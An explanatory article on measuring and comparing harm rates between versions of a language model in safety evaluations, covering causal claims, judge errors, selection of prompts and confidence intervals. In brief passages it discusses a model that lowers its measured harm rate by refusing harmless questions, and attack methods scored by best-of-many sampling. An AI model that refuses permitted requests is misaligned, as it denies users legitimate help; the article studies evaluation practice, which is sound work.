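# Observed Differences and Causal Claims in AI Safety Evaluations

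## Kinds of claim about a difference in harm rates

In a safety evaluation of a language model, an evaluator sends the model a set of prompts, many of which it should refuse. A judge, either a person or another model, decides which responses break a stated rule and therefore count as harmful. The harm rate is the share of responses judged harmful. Developers often run such a test on a new release and publish the result beside that of the old one. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that offer access to their own models and found that six publish safety comparisons between versions.

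A lower harm rate for the new release can support several statements, from a report of the counts to a claim about which change in training lowered the rate. People easily confuse these statements, but the evidence can be complete for one and missing for another.

In an invented example, an evaluator gives the same 1,000 prompts to version A of a model and to its successor, version B. Each version is a fixed model plus the settings and safeguards in place during the test. A gives 120 harmful responses and B gives 78, so the harm rate falls from 12.0% to 7.8%, a drop of 4.2 percentage points. Sixty prompts draw a harmful response from both versions, 60 from A only and 18 from B only. Neither version responds harmfully to the other 862. The developer made two changes between A and B. It added a new safety dataset of example prompts with acceptable responses, and it lengthened the reinforcement-learning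 stage, in which the model produces responses and a scoring system rewards the better ones.

### Five claims from one test

Someone with these figures in hand might say any of the following:

1. B failed less often than A on these prompts.
2. B would fail less often than A on prompts of this kind.
3. Replacing A with B causes fewer failures.
4. The new dataset caused the fall.
5. B is safer than A.

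The claim that version B failed less often on these prompts is about the observed difference, the gap between two measured harm rates, and not its cause. The counts are enough to establish it, provided the evaluator applied the same rule, the same judge and comparable settings to both versions.

The claim about prompts of this kind also covers prompts that nobody has run. To support it, evaluators need to explain where the 1,000 prompts came from and what larger collection they represent, and estimate how much the result might have changed with a different sample of prompts.

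The claim that replacing A with B causes fewer failures is about a version effect, which is the change in harm rate from swapping one whole version for the other on the same inputs. This claim also implies that more of the responses would have been harmful if A had answered the inputs that B answered. The evidence has to rule out the possibility that B had fewer failures only because it had easier inputs or a more lenient judge.

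The claim that the dataset lowered the harm rate is about one part of the difference between the versions. An intervention is one named change meant to lower the harm rate, and an intervention effect is the change in harm rate that it causes with everything else held the same. Supporting this claim requires a comparison in which the dataset varies and the reinforcement-learning stage does not, and the example has no such comparison.

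"B is safer" adds a value judgement. It requires a definition of safety and a reason to think that this harm rate tracks it. Neither this claim nor the claim about the dataset requires the other. A version can be safer for reasons that nobody understands, and a good dataset could lower the harm rate while another change in the same release made the model worse overall. So the five claims don't quite form a sequence in which each includes the ones before it.

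### Descriptive, inferential and evaluative claims

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) use an imaginary clinical trial to separate claims of this sort. Researchers randomly assign patients to the standard treatment or a new one. Over three years, 40% of patients survive on the standard treatment and 65% on the new one. The claim that the survival rate is higher on the new treatment is descriptive and covers only the people in the study.

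A doctor who concludes that the new treatment would keep more patients alive in general makes an inferential claim. She uses the two observed survival rates to estimate the rates that the whole patient population would have under each treatment, which she cannot observe. Statisticians call the exact quantity to be estimated an estimand. If she then calls the new treatment superior, she makes an evaluative claim, which depends on whether three-year survival is a good enough indicator of superiority when side effects, cost and access may also matter.

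She wants to compare the estimands, and the observed rates are evidence about them. Comparing two-year survival under the new treatment with three-year survival under the old one would be a mistake, however many patients took part, because they are different quantities. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that tests of AI systems often contain mismatches like this one, which confidence intervals do not reveal.

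In the running example, the counts of 120 and 78 are descriptive, the claim about prompts of this kind is inferential, and "B is safer" is evaluative. An exact harm rate gives little support to the evaluative claim if the rule for marking responses as harmful is a bad one. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a rule that marks a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". Anyone could apply this rule with perfect accuracy, but the result would have no bearing on safety. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual fault is that practitioners go straight from a broad notion such as safety to a test, without first writing down which meaning they intend to measure.

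The counts don't show whether B's 78 harmful responses are as mild as A's 120 or more serious. They also don't show whether B refuses harmless requests. A model that refused everything would have a harm rate of zero under most scoring rules, but few people would want to call it the safest model available.

The threefold scheme has no separate category for causal claims, and in a clinical trial it hardly needs one. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything but the treatment, so an inference about survival is also an inference about the treatment's effect. When two model versions are compared, an inference about the difference in their harm rates is not automatically an inference about what caused it.

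### Potential outcomes

The standard way to state a causal claim exactly is in terms of potential outcomes, the results that would follow under each of the available choices. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, carry the notation over to language models. Let *a* be one setting of the system, such as a training recipe, a system prompt or a whole version, and let *a′* be an alternative. *Y*(*a*) is the result if the system were set to *a*. The effect of choosing *a* over *a′* is the mean of the differences:

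E[*Y*(*a*) − *Y*(*a′*)]

E is the average over the cases of interest. In the example, each case is a prompt, and *Y* is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other. Setting the system to B rather than A changes *Y* by −1 on the 60 prompts where only A failed, +1 on the 18 where only B failed, and 0 on the remaining 922. The mean change is (18 − 60) / 1,000 = −0.042, the same 4.2-point difference as before.

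Under this definition, an effect is always relative to an alternative, so "the effect of B" has no meaning until it is compared with something else, such as A. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, found this point missing from much of the older philosophy of causation. The definition also requires both results for the same case, and usually one of them can't be observed. Holland named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. For example, a fourth-grader can spend the year on a new arithmetic course or on the standard one, so no one can see that child's test score at the end of both.

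Causal inference is easier in some cases, such as Holland's example of a light switch, where one can flick the switch on and off and, for practical purposes, see both results for the same room. This inference assumes that the response to the switch doesn't depend on when one tries it, and that trying one position doesn't affect the next trial.

A fixed language model is much more like the light switch than the fourth-grader, because an evaluator can send a prompt to A, send the identical prompt to B in a fresh conversation, and look at both responses. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, build a method on this, in which a simulator reruns any candidate model on stored inputs. They state that the store must include every input that affects the model's behaviour, such as retrieved documents, and that their argument covers only single-round use in which the model keeps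 no memory. In a longer conversation, a user's second message depends on the first reply, so A and B soon stop receiving the same inputs.

Models' responses also vary partly at random, so one run per prompt captures only one of the responses each version might produce. If the test is fair, the observed difference of −0.042 is an estimate of the version effect on these 1,000 prompts, and repeated runs would make it more precise.

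### What the test cannot identify

None of this extends to the dataset. John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which Holland regards as almost an exact statement of a causal effect, requires two instances that share every circumstance except one. Two runs of the same prompt, one on A and one on B, meet that condition if "the version" counts as a single circumstance. A claim about the dataset requires treating parts of the version as separate circumstances, and two of those parts changed together, so the runs no longer meet the condition.

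The table below gives five invented accounts of how the dataset and the longer reinforcement-learning stage might each affect the harm rate. All five fit the test result exactly.

| What the two changes do | Neither change (A) | Dataset only | Longer stage only | Both changes (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset does all the work | 12.0% | 7.8% | 12.0% | 7.8% |
| The longer stage does all the work | 12.0% | 12.0% | 7.8% | 7.8% |
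| They share it equally | 12.0% | 9.9% | 9.9% | 7.8% |
| They work only in combination | 12.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% | 7.8% |
| The dataset helps and the longer stage harms | 12.0% | 5.0% | 14.8% | 7.8% |

Only the outer columns describe versions that exist. Running a million prompts instead of a thousand would make the estimates of 12.0 and 7.8 more precise but would provide no information about the two columns in between.

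This is a failure of identifiability. An effect is identifiable if, under stated assumptions, unlimited data of the kind being collected would leave only one possible value for it. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, traces the term to a 1949 article by the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who wanted to separate statistical problems from identification problems. Statistical problems come from having a finite sample and shrink as the sample grows, while identification problems would remain even with an infinite sample of the same kind of data.

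The same thing can happen when changes are not bundled. Frauen and colleagues describe an evaluation that relies entirely on a model judge biased towards long responses, with no human ratings to check it against. Adding more judged examples then gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. A very large test set can be more misleading, because the narrow margin of error makes the result look strong.

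Manski allows either stronger assumptions or a different kind of data as a solution. The developer of B might assume that a longer reinforcement-learning stage has no effect on harmful responses. The whole 4.2-point difference would then be due to the dataset, but this conclusion is only as credible as the assumption, which the test does not support. To get a different kind of data, the developer could fill in one of the middle columns by training and testing a version with only one of the two changes (matched runs).

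Even then, "the effect of the dataset" can refer to more than one quantity, because the effect depends on the rest of the recipe. If the changes work only in combination, adding the dataset to A's recipe does nothing, while adding it to a recipe that already has the longer stage lowers the harm rate by 4.2 points. This is another instance of Holland's point about alternatives.

The intervention itself may also be vague. *Compared to What?* (2026), a paper on experiments that alter a prompt and observe the output, applies a principle from the causal-inference literature that an intervention has no single effect if it could take many forms with different results. "Adding a safety dataset" could mean adding five thousand examples or five hundred thousand, using outright refusals or careful partial answers, and supplementing the old material or replacing it. Researchers can specify the intervention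 tightly enough that the remaining variation does not change the result, or they can deliberately vary its form and show that the effect remains stable.

### Who needs which claim

A buyer choosing between A and B often needs to know only the version effect. The buyer will install one whole version or the other, and the customers don't care which ingredient caused the difference. Holland gives the parallel case of a state education director who must pick one reading programme for every first-grader and so wants to know the average effect.

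The buyer has two other worries. First, the average hides the 18 prompts on which B failed and A did not. Some of those failures may be chance, but a company whose users mostly send similar requests could do worse by upgrading. Second, the version on sale may not be the version tested. Providers can change system prompts, the classifiers that screen output, or the rules that route requests to different models, all without changing the version name. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine providers they examined published enough for an outsider to confirm that the system it serves is the one it evaluated. A version effect measured on one bundle of components may be a poor guide to the effect in another bundle with the same name.

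A developer deciding what to keep for the next model, by contrast, needs to know the effect of each ingredient, because the next model will reuse them separately. If the dataset alone caused the drop in the harm rate, the longer stage wastes computing time. If the longer stage raises the harm rate, dropping it would lower the rate from 7.8% to 5.0%, but a team that credited "the new recipe" as a whole would never find out.

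*AgentX* (2026) describes software agents that propose and test changes to an industrial recommender system. For each trial, the system records separately whether the result improved and whether the training logs confirm every step of the explanation the agents declared beforehand. In one trial, a change to the ranking model raised a standard score of ranking quality by 0.0003, but the system did not record the gain because the logs did not confirm the whole explanation. After a one-line repair to the same change, the gain was 0.0022 and the logs confirmed every step. This is a single case with small numbers, and logs that agree with an explanation are weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, since the same logs might also fit a rival explanation. Still, the rule protects developers from building on gains they can't explain.

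Regulators may need either claim, depending on the decision. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes that an assessor justify the evidence required in light of the claim, the severity of possible errors and whether those errors could be reversed. Where the evidence leaves several credible possibilities open, such as the five accounts in the table, the assessor should check whether the same action would be justified under each. If the regulator is deciding whether B may replace A on harm rate alone, the answer is the same under all five accounts, because B's rate is 7.8% in each. If the regulator is deciding whether to credit the dataset as a safeguard, or to require other developers to adopt something like it, the answer depends on which account is correct. Under the second account, such a requirement would burden a whole industry without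 preventing any harm.

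## Checking that both versions were measured alike

The gap between A's 12.0% and B's 7.8% is informative only if the evaluator measured both versions the same way. An evaluator or reader can check six things: what each rate estimates, the prompts, the settings, the number of attempts per prompt, the judge, and the safeguards around the model. A mismatch in any of them can create a gap between versions that behave identically or hide a real difference.

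### The quantity and the prompts

A "harm rate" can be the share of responses that break the rule, the share of prompts that draw at least one such response, or the share of conversations that contain one. It can count every violation or only the severe ones. Each is a reasonable measure, but subtracting one from another gives a number with no clear meaning. In a report, the mismatch usually appears as a change of denominator ("responses" for the old release, "conversations" for the new) or as a severity threshold given for only one release.

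Different prompts also change the quantity being measured. Frauen and colleagues give the example of a router, software that chooses a model for each query. If it sends harder queries to the larger model, that model's logged results will look worse than if both models had answered the same queries. A developer who tests A on last year's prompts and B on this year's has the same problem. Typical signs of this problem are a different number of prompts, a new benchmark version number, or a score for the old release that matches an earlier document to the last digit.

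The mix of topics also affects the measured harm rate. A model that fails on 20% of prompts about one topic and 4% of prompts about another has a harm rate of 12.0% on an even mix, but 7.8% if only 24% of the prompts are about the first topic. Chouldechova and colleagues add that test designers have no principled way to make prompts equally difficult across topics, so one topic may get the equivalent of a novice test and another the equivalent of a graduate-level test.

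Using identical prompts doesn't guarantee that both versions were measured alike. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a developer whose team has put the test prompts into the new version's training data without the evaluator's knowledge. The evaluator repeats the same procedure, but the new score is no longer comparable with the old one.

The prompts may also fail to represent harmful requests. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts by Chu and colleagues, who had reported that models complied with 31% to 52% of them on a single attempt, and with over 80% in some categories. One prompt asks about the paid subscription model of adult websites. Of the ten prompts about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found one where complying would clearly violate the provider's policy, two where it clearly would not, and seven that were borderline. On a set like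 this, a new version could lower its "harm rate" by refusing harmless questions. A very high failure rate for an otherwise cautious model is a good reason to read a sample of the prompts.

### Settings and number of attempts

The settings include the system prompt, the limit on response length, and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words. If a report gives one set of settings for two releases, or gives only "default settings", readers can't tell whether the settings matched, because defaults can change between releases.

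Settings can also affect how well a scoring rule works. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that an instruction to reason step by step cut models' average accuracy on a set of science questions from 79.6% to 14.2%. The scorer read only the first character of each response, and the answer was no longer there. Extracting the answers properly from the same responses brought accuracy back to 75.5%. A safety test that looks for a refusal in the opening words could go wrong in the same way if B reasons before it refuses. This is a strong reason to keep full responses, so that anyone can score them again.

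The limit on response length is worth checking separately. Mazeika and colleagues found that measured harm rates fall as models produce longer responses. Chouldechova and colleagues doubt that extra words at the end make a harmful response harmless, and suspect that the judge's error rate varies with length. If they are right, a longer limit for B could lower its score with no change in its behaviour.

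The number of attempts can have a much larger effect. Chouldechova and colleagues reanalysed a comparison in which Huang and colleagues reported that their method of eliciting harmful responses succeeded on 89% of prompts and a rival method on 31%. Huang and colleagues scored one response per prompt for the rival method. For their own, they generated 392 responses per prompt (eight under each of 49 settings) and used a scoring model to pick the one most likely to count as a success. The 89% is therefore a rough estimate of how often at least one of 392 responses is harmful.

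If each attempt at a prompt has an independent probability *p* of giving a harmful response, the probability of at least one in *K* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

A prompt that fails with probability *p* = 0.01 on each attempt has about a 0.98 chance of failing at least once in *K* = 392 attempts, and so of being counted as a failure. We therefore can't tell from the two percentages whether the rival method was as good.

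Chouldechova and colleagues then ran their own test on the same 100 prompts. For the larger of two Llama 2 chat models, the rate of harmful responses in one attempt stayed near 20% under all but the most random settings. The rate of getting at least one harmful response in 49 attempts rose as the settings became more random. Randomness made many prompts less likely to produce a harmful response, but it raised the probability for others from practically zero to slightly above it. The average therefore stayed about the same, while many more prompts had a chance of producing a harmful response at least once.

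Two versions with the same one-attempt rate can therefore have very different rates over many attempts. Suppose that B's 7.8% came from 78 prompts that always fail and 922 that never do. Ten attempts at each prompt would still give 7.8%. If every prompt instead failed 7.8% of the time, ten attempts would produce at least one failure on 56% of the prompts. A developer who worries about persistent users might well prefer the ten-attempt rate, but would have to use it for both versions.

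Phrases such as "at least one" or "best of", or a sample count in a footnote, may reveal that the two versions were given different numbers of attempts. Often a paper contains no such clue. Chouldechova and colleagues report that definitions of success rates were frequently ambiguous and that the calculation was often missing from the released code. Readers can rarely correct the comparison afterwards unless the evaluator logged the individual responses.

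### How a judge's errors change the harm rate

A judge can miss harmful responses and flag harmless ones. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it flags. Responses of both kinds contribute to the measured harm rate. If the true rate is *h*, harmful responses contribute TPR × *h* and harmless ones contribute FPR × (1 − *h*), so:

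expected measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

When the judge has the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) for both versions, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (TPR − FPR). An imperfect judge that does better than chance therefore shrinks the gap but keeps its direction. If the error rates differ between the versions, the measured gap can be wrong in both size and direction.

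Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case with two systems that each respond harmfully half the time. The judge is right about 80% of the responses from each system, but it has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 for one, and a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 for the other. The equation then gives expected measured rates of 0.46 and 0.60. Readers therefore can't rule out an artefact of this size if a report gives only the judge's overall accuracy, even separately for each version.

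A similar problem arose in a real safety test. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) sent 225 adversarial prompts each to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 and had each model judge the other's responses. The judges flagged 60.9% of GPT-4o's responses and 40.0% of Claude's. One of the researchers then read every flagged response and found usable harmful content in 45.8% of all GPT-4o's responses and in none of Claude's. GPT-4o had often counted Claude's structured refusals as compliance.

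The manual check was weak in some respects because one person read each response once and kept no record of the individual decisions. Three automated graders using a published rubric all gave GPT-4o a higher rate than Claude, although they gave Claude a low rate instead of zero.

If the evaluator knows the judge's error rates, rearranging the equation gives an estimate of the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

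Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges and adds a confidence interval. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula and works out how the estimate varies when the error rates come from a limited sample of human labels.

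The table applies the correction to the running example under two invented sets of error rates.

| Judge's error rates | A | B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.0% | 7.8% | 4.2 |
| TPR 0.90 and FPR 0.02 for both versions | 11.4% | 6.6% | 4.8 |
| The same, except TPR 0.60 for B | 11.4% | 10.0% | 1.4 |

If the judge makes errors at the same rates on both versions, the corrected gap is slightly wider than the measured one. The last row assumes that the new safety dataset taught B to surround harmful content with warnings and partial refusals, and that the judge mistakes many of these responses for real refusals. B's true rate is then 10.0%, and about two-thirds of the measured drop is due to the judge's errors. The counts of 120 and 78 are the same in every row, so they can't show which row is right.

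### Checking the judge for each version

The same judge, with the same instructions, should score both versions, because judges differ in the mistakes they tend to make. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of how well models respect human rights, the judges based on Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable responses, while the ChatGPT judge did the reverse. Changing the judge can also reverse a ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results from Andriushchenko and colleagues in which a rule-based judge gave Claude Haiku a rate of 24% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%, while a ChatGPT judge gave them 64% and 36%.

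The judge's instructions, like the judge itself, need to be the same for both versions. According to *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), rewording the safety policy changed the pass/fail verdict on 2.9% to 7.4% of items. Adding irrelevant details to the policy, such as version numbers, changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. Changes of this size could account for a 4.2-point gap between the versions.

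Updating the judge model counts as changing the judge, even when the update is an improvement. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that judge whether documents are relevant to a search. Moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 nearly doubled the exact-match score, but it also caused regressions, in which the newer model lost a capability the older one had, at a rate of 6.7%.

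Human judges' standards may drift too. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) argues that people's standards for model responses have risen, and tests whether changes in the prompts or the models could instead explain the trend in "both are bad" votes. An evaluator who has A's old responses on file should have them judged again, mixed in with B's. An earlier date on A's score, or a judge identified only by a product name, suggests that nobody rejudged A's responses.

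Even a fixed judge can treat two versions differently. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, compared three model judges' verdicts on coding agents, models that carry out software tasks, with the results of running the software's own tests. The outcome was task success, not harm, but the same equation applies. Across 35 agents, all three judges wrongly accepted failed work more often when it came from a more capable agent. For one upgrade, the tests showed a change of −0.4 points (interval −5.2 to +4.4), while two judges' verdicts showed improvements of 8.0 and 9.6 points. Software tests are an imperfect reference too, and independent human review of the work was still pending.

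Correcting the new version's score with the judge's error rates on the old version can make the comparison less accurate. In Li's data, it raised the average error of the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The last row of the table shows how this can happen. If the evaluator corrects B's score with A's error rates, B's rate comes out at 6.6% instead of the true 10.0%, and the gap at 4.8 points instead of the true 1.4. The uncorrected gap was closer, at 4.2 points.

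*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case where correcting both models with shared error rates made a wrong answer much worse. On a set of biology questions, one model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than another. One judge's raw verdicts put the more accurate model 12.7 points behind, and the shared correction put it 33.0 points behind. The formula divides by TPR − FPR, so a poor judge magnifies any mismatch between the models' error rates. In this case, TPR − FPR was about 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other. Correcting each model with its own error rates removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points, too wide to show which model was more accurate.

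#### Comparing the judge with human labels

To find the judge's error rates for each version, people need to label some responses from each, including some that the judge did not flag. In the last row of the table, B gives 100 harmful responses, of which the judge flags 60 and misses 40. A gives about 114, of which the judge misses about 11. If people label 300 unflagged responses from each version, they should find about 13 harmful ones from B and about 4 from A. Scaling B's 13 up to all 922 of its unflagged responses gives about 40, the number the judge missed.

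Checking only the flagged responses would reveal none of this. Riegler and colleagues manually checked only flagged responses, so they describe their harm rates as lower bounds.

The labellers should not know which version produced a response or what the judge decided. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this biases labels towards it. Having too few labels can also produce impossible corrected rates. On one dataset in the same study, only three labelled examples could be used to estimate one of the error rates, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.

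A different method, prediction-powered inference, starts from the human labels and uses the judge to adjust them:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all responses − judge's rate in the sample)

The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts track the human labels. Suppose people label a random sample of 200 of B's responses and find 10.5% harmful, while the judge flags 8.5% of the same 200 and 7.8% of all 1,000. The sample seems to contain slightly more harm than the full set, so with λ = 1 the estimate falls to 9.8%. If the judge's verdicts are unrelated to the human labels, λ is near zero and the estimate stays close to 10.5%.

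In Fiedler's biology case, this method got the direction of the difference right but overestimated its size, at 14.9 points. It also doesn't save much labelling. Li found that with 80 labelled tasks, adding the judge's verdicts narrowed the interval for a difference between two versions by only 5%.

Some common reassurances about judges are weaker than they look:

- Many teams re-score a fixed set of labelled responses to see whether the judge has changed. As Li points out, such a set can't reveal errors that B's new style of response causes, because B's responses aren't in it.
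- *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) flipped labels at random in 1,000 simulations and found that its model rankings stayed stable, but notes that this does not rule out systematic bias.
- A single validation study may have used other models' responses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found signs that judges favour models from their own family, and recommends measuring the error for each pair of model and judge.

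A judge may also decline to score some responses. One of the three automated graders that Riegler and colleagues used left 41 of GPT-4o's responses and 10 of Claude's unscored. It rated 13.6% of GPT-4o's remaining responses and 1.9% of Claude's as harmful. Over all 225 responses, the rates would be about 29% and 6% if every unscored response was harmful, and about 11% and 2% if none was. GPT-4o's rate is higher even if all of Claude's unscored responses were harmful and none of GPT-4o's were (11% against 6%), but a small gap would disappear or reverse under the same assumptions. UDHRBench found that Fanar's safety filter was especially likely to refuse to judge the bad responses, so leaving out unscored responses can make the worse version look better than it is.

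A report should give the judge's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) for each version, the number of human labels used to estimate them, and the number of responses without a score. Fiedler also recommends reporting how much TPR − FPR differs between the models, with a confidence interval, and weakening the claim if the difference is large. Chouldechova and colleagues found that studies rarely report a judge's performance separately for each model.

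### Safeguards around the model

A version includes its safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests or responses, so these belong in the comparison. If an evaluator tests A through a developer interface with no filter and B inside the finished product, the filter might account for the whole fall, even though A's users had a filter too. If the evaluator tests each version with the safeguards its users get, the gap is a fair estimate of the version effect.

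The components around a model can make a large difference. In another experiment by Riegler and colleagues, a small model inside a purpose-built system found all nine planted software flaws. After the researchers removed the hand-made components, it found none that they could confirm by running the program. An evaluation may have tested different setups if its report gives a model name for one release and a product name for the other, or mentions a filter only once. Blocked responses also have to be counted the same way for both versions. If an evaluator left them out for A but counted them as safe for B, that alone would lower B's rate.

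### Prompts chosen from the old version's failures

Developers often build a test from prompts on which an earlier version failed, as OpenAI has done for some of its published tests. Such a test can show whether known problems persist, but it is biased as a comparison between the versions.

On all 1,000 prompts in the running example, harmful responses fall from 120 with A to 78 with B, a reduction of 35%. If the developer keeps only the 120 prompts on which A failed, B fails on 60 of them, and the reduction becomes 50%. This selection removes the 18 prompts on which only B failed. Because A failed on every remaining prompt, B can only match A or do better, so the test can't detect new failures.

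Testing B only on prompts that A failed would create an apparent improvement even if the two versions were identical. If each of 1,000 prompts draws a harmful response from either version 30% of the time, running A once on each prompt should produce about 300 failures. B should then fail on about 90 of those 300 prompts, so the harm rate would seem to fall from 100% to 30%. This is because A's failures on those prompts would be partly due to chance, which doesn't carry over to the next run.

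Statisticians call this regression to the mean, which means that cases chosen for an extreme result tend to give a less extreme one the next time. B also fails on about 210 of the 700 prompts that A had passed, which brings its total on the full set back to 300.

Some prompts fail every time and would not show this effect, but in their tests Chouldechova and colleagues found many Llama 2 prompts with failure probabilities between zero and one, especially at high temperatures. A list of A's known failures therefore depends partly on which prompts A happened to fail when it was tested. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) addresses the same variation by trying to predict which prompts with no failures in a few runs would fail in a longer series.

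Selecting the prompts on which A's responses were flagged also selects some of the judge's mistakes. With a false positive rate of 0.02, about 18 of A's 120 flagged responses are harmless. Unless the judge also wrongly flags B's response to the same prompt, B appears to have fixed a failure that never occurred. Li similarly warns that tasks on which two agents' outcomes differ contain a disproportionate share of the errors in the reference labels.

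The simplest remedy is to run A again on the selected prompts, several times if possible, and discard the responses used to select them. In the example where every prompt fails 30% of the time, A's rate on the 300 chosen prompts would also drop to about 30%, and the apparent improvement would disappear. In the running example, if A failed on 90 of its 120 prompts in a second run, the fair comparison would be A's 90 failures against B's 60, a reduction of a third. This comparison would still cover only prompts on which A was known to be weak, so it would miss B's new failures on other prompts.

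Finding those failures requires prompts that the evaluator chose without reference to either version's results. They could be a random sample of real requests, or prompts that people wrote to a fixed plan before anyone ran the models. Using prompts that a third model failed on can bias the comparison, because that model may share more weaknesses with A than with B. Dropping prompts as too easy because A always handles them safely can also bias it, since B might fail on some of them.

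The evaluator should rerun the old version, A, whenever the test's prompts, settings, judge or judge instructions change. Outside evaluators may be unable to do this because the provider has withdrawn A. If they have A's saved responses, they can still apply a new judge or scoring rule to them, but they can't see how A would have responded to new prompts. If A is no longer available, the new version B's score on the changed test can't be validly compared with A's published results.

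## Stating the uncertainty of a difference

Even if the evaluator measured A and B in the same way, the 4.2-point gap depends partly on which 1,000 prompts were in the test and on chance variation in the responses. Another sample of similar prompts might have given a gap of 3 points, or 5. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how to state this uncertainty with standard statistical methods. They treat the prompts as a random sample from a much larger, unseen collection and estimate how much the result would vary between samples.

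The standard error is the typical size of that variation. In a large sample, a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. The "95%" means that if evaluators repeated the test many times with fresh prompts, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true value.

### An interval for the difference

Many reports give an interval for each version's harm rate, but a comparison needs an interval for the difference. Miller recommends a paired comparison, which works from the difference on each prompt:

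1. Score each response 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is not.
2. On each prompt, subtract B's score from A's, so that a positive number means B did better.
3. Average these differences over all the prompts.
4. Divide their standard deviation by the square root of the number of prompts to get the standard error.
5. Add and subtract 1.96 standard errors.

In the running example, the differences are +1 on 60 prompts, −1 on 18 and 0 on the rest, with an average of 0.042. The versions differ on 7.8% of the prompts, so the standard error is:

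√[(0.078 − 0.042²) / 1,000] = 0.0087

That is 0.87 percentage points, and the 95% interval for the fall runs from 2.5 to 5.9 points.

A reader who has only the two published harm rates can't do this calculation. The alternative is to find a standard error for each rate from √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*], which gives 1.028 points for A and 0.848 for B, and combine them as if the versions had answered separate sets of prompts:

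√(1.028² + 0.848²) = 1.33 points

This unpaired interval runs from 1.6 to 6.8 points, about half as wide again as the paired one.

Pairing helps because the versions tend to fail on the same prompts. If their failures were unrelated, about 9 of the 1,000 prompts would draw a harmful response from both, but 60 did. When a sample happens to include many difficult prompts, both harm rates go up and the gap between them changes much less. The unpaired formula counts that shared movement as uncertainty about the gap. Miller gives the exact relation, where SE is a standard error and *r* is the correlation between the two versions' scores:

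paired SE² = SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2 × *r* × SE(A) × SE(B)

The correlation in the example is 0.58, so an unpaired test would need about 2,300 prompts per version to match the precision that pairing achieves with 1,000. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, reports correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for leading models on popular benchmarks. A developer who doesn't want to release results for every prompt can publish the correlation instead, and readers can use it to work out the paired interval.

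McNemar's test, a related significance test, uses only the prompts on which the versions differ. If A and B were equally likely to be the one that failed, a split of 60 to 18 would be like getting 60 heads in 78 tosses of a fair coin. A split at least that uneven would have a probability below 1 in 100,000. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026) uses this test to compare models on identical questions because it can detect smaller differences than an unpaired test.

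### Overlapping intervals

The intervals for two harm rates can overlap even when the interval for their difference excludes zero, so checking for overlap, as people often do, can miss a difference. In the running example the intervals don't overlap, with A's running from 10.0% to 14.0% and B's from 6.1% to 9.5%. If the evaluator had used 500 prompts and every count had been half as large, A's interval would be 9.2% to 14.8% and B's 5.4% to 10.2%, which overlap. The paired interval for the difference would still exclude zero, at 1.8 to 6.6 points, and so would the wider unpaired interval, at 0.5 to 7.9 points.

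The overlap check is too strict because it adds the two margins of error together. For both rates to be at the unfavourable ends of their intervals, chance would have to push A's rate up and B's rate down at the same time, which is less likely than either error alone. If two 95% intervals of equal width just touch, the *p*-value for the difference is about 0.006, as Ian Arawjo notes in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*. (A *p*-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if there were no true difference. By convention, a result is "significant" if its *p*-value is below 0.05.)

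Arawjo also found that when AI companies do draw error bars, they usually show one standard error on each side, often without a label. Such a bar is only about a 68% interval. If two of them just touch, the unpaired *p*-value is about 0.16, so readers can make the opposite mistake and see a clear difference where the evidence is weak. An interval for the difference itself avoids both mistakes.

### Prompts that share a source

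All these intervals assume that the 1,000 prompts are independent of each other. Prompts in safety tests often are not, because it is easy to write a few templates and fill them in many ways. If B has learned to refuse one variant of a template, it will probably refuse most of the others, so ten variants provide less information than ten unrelated prompts.

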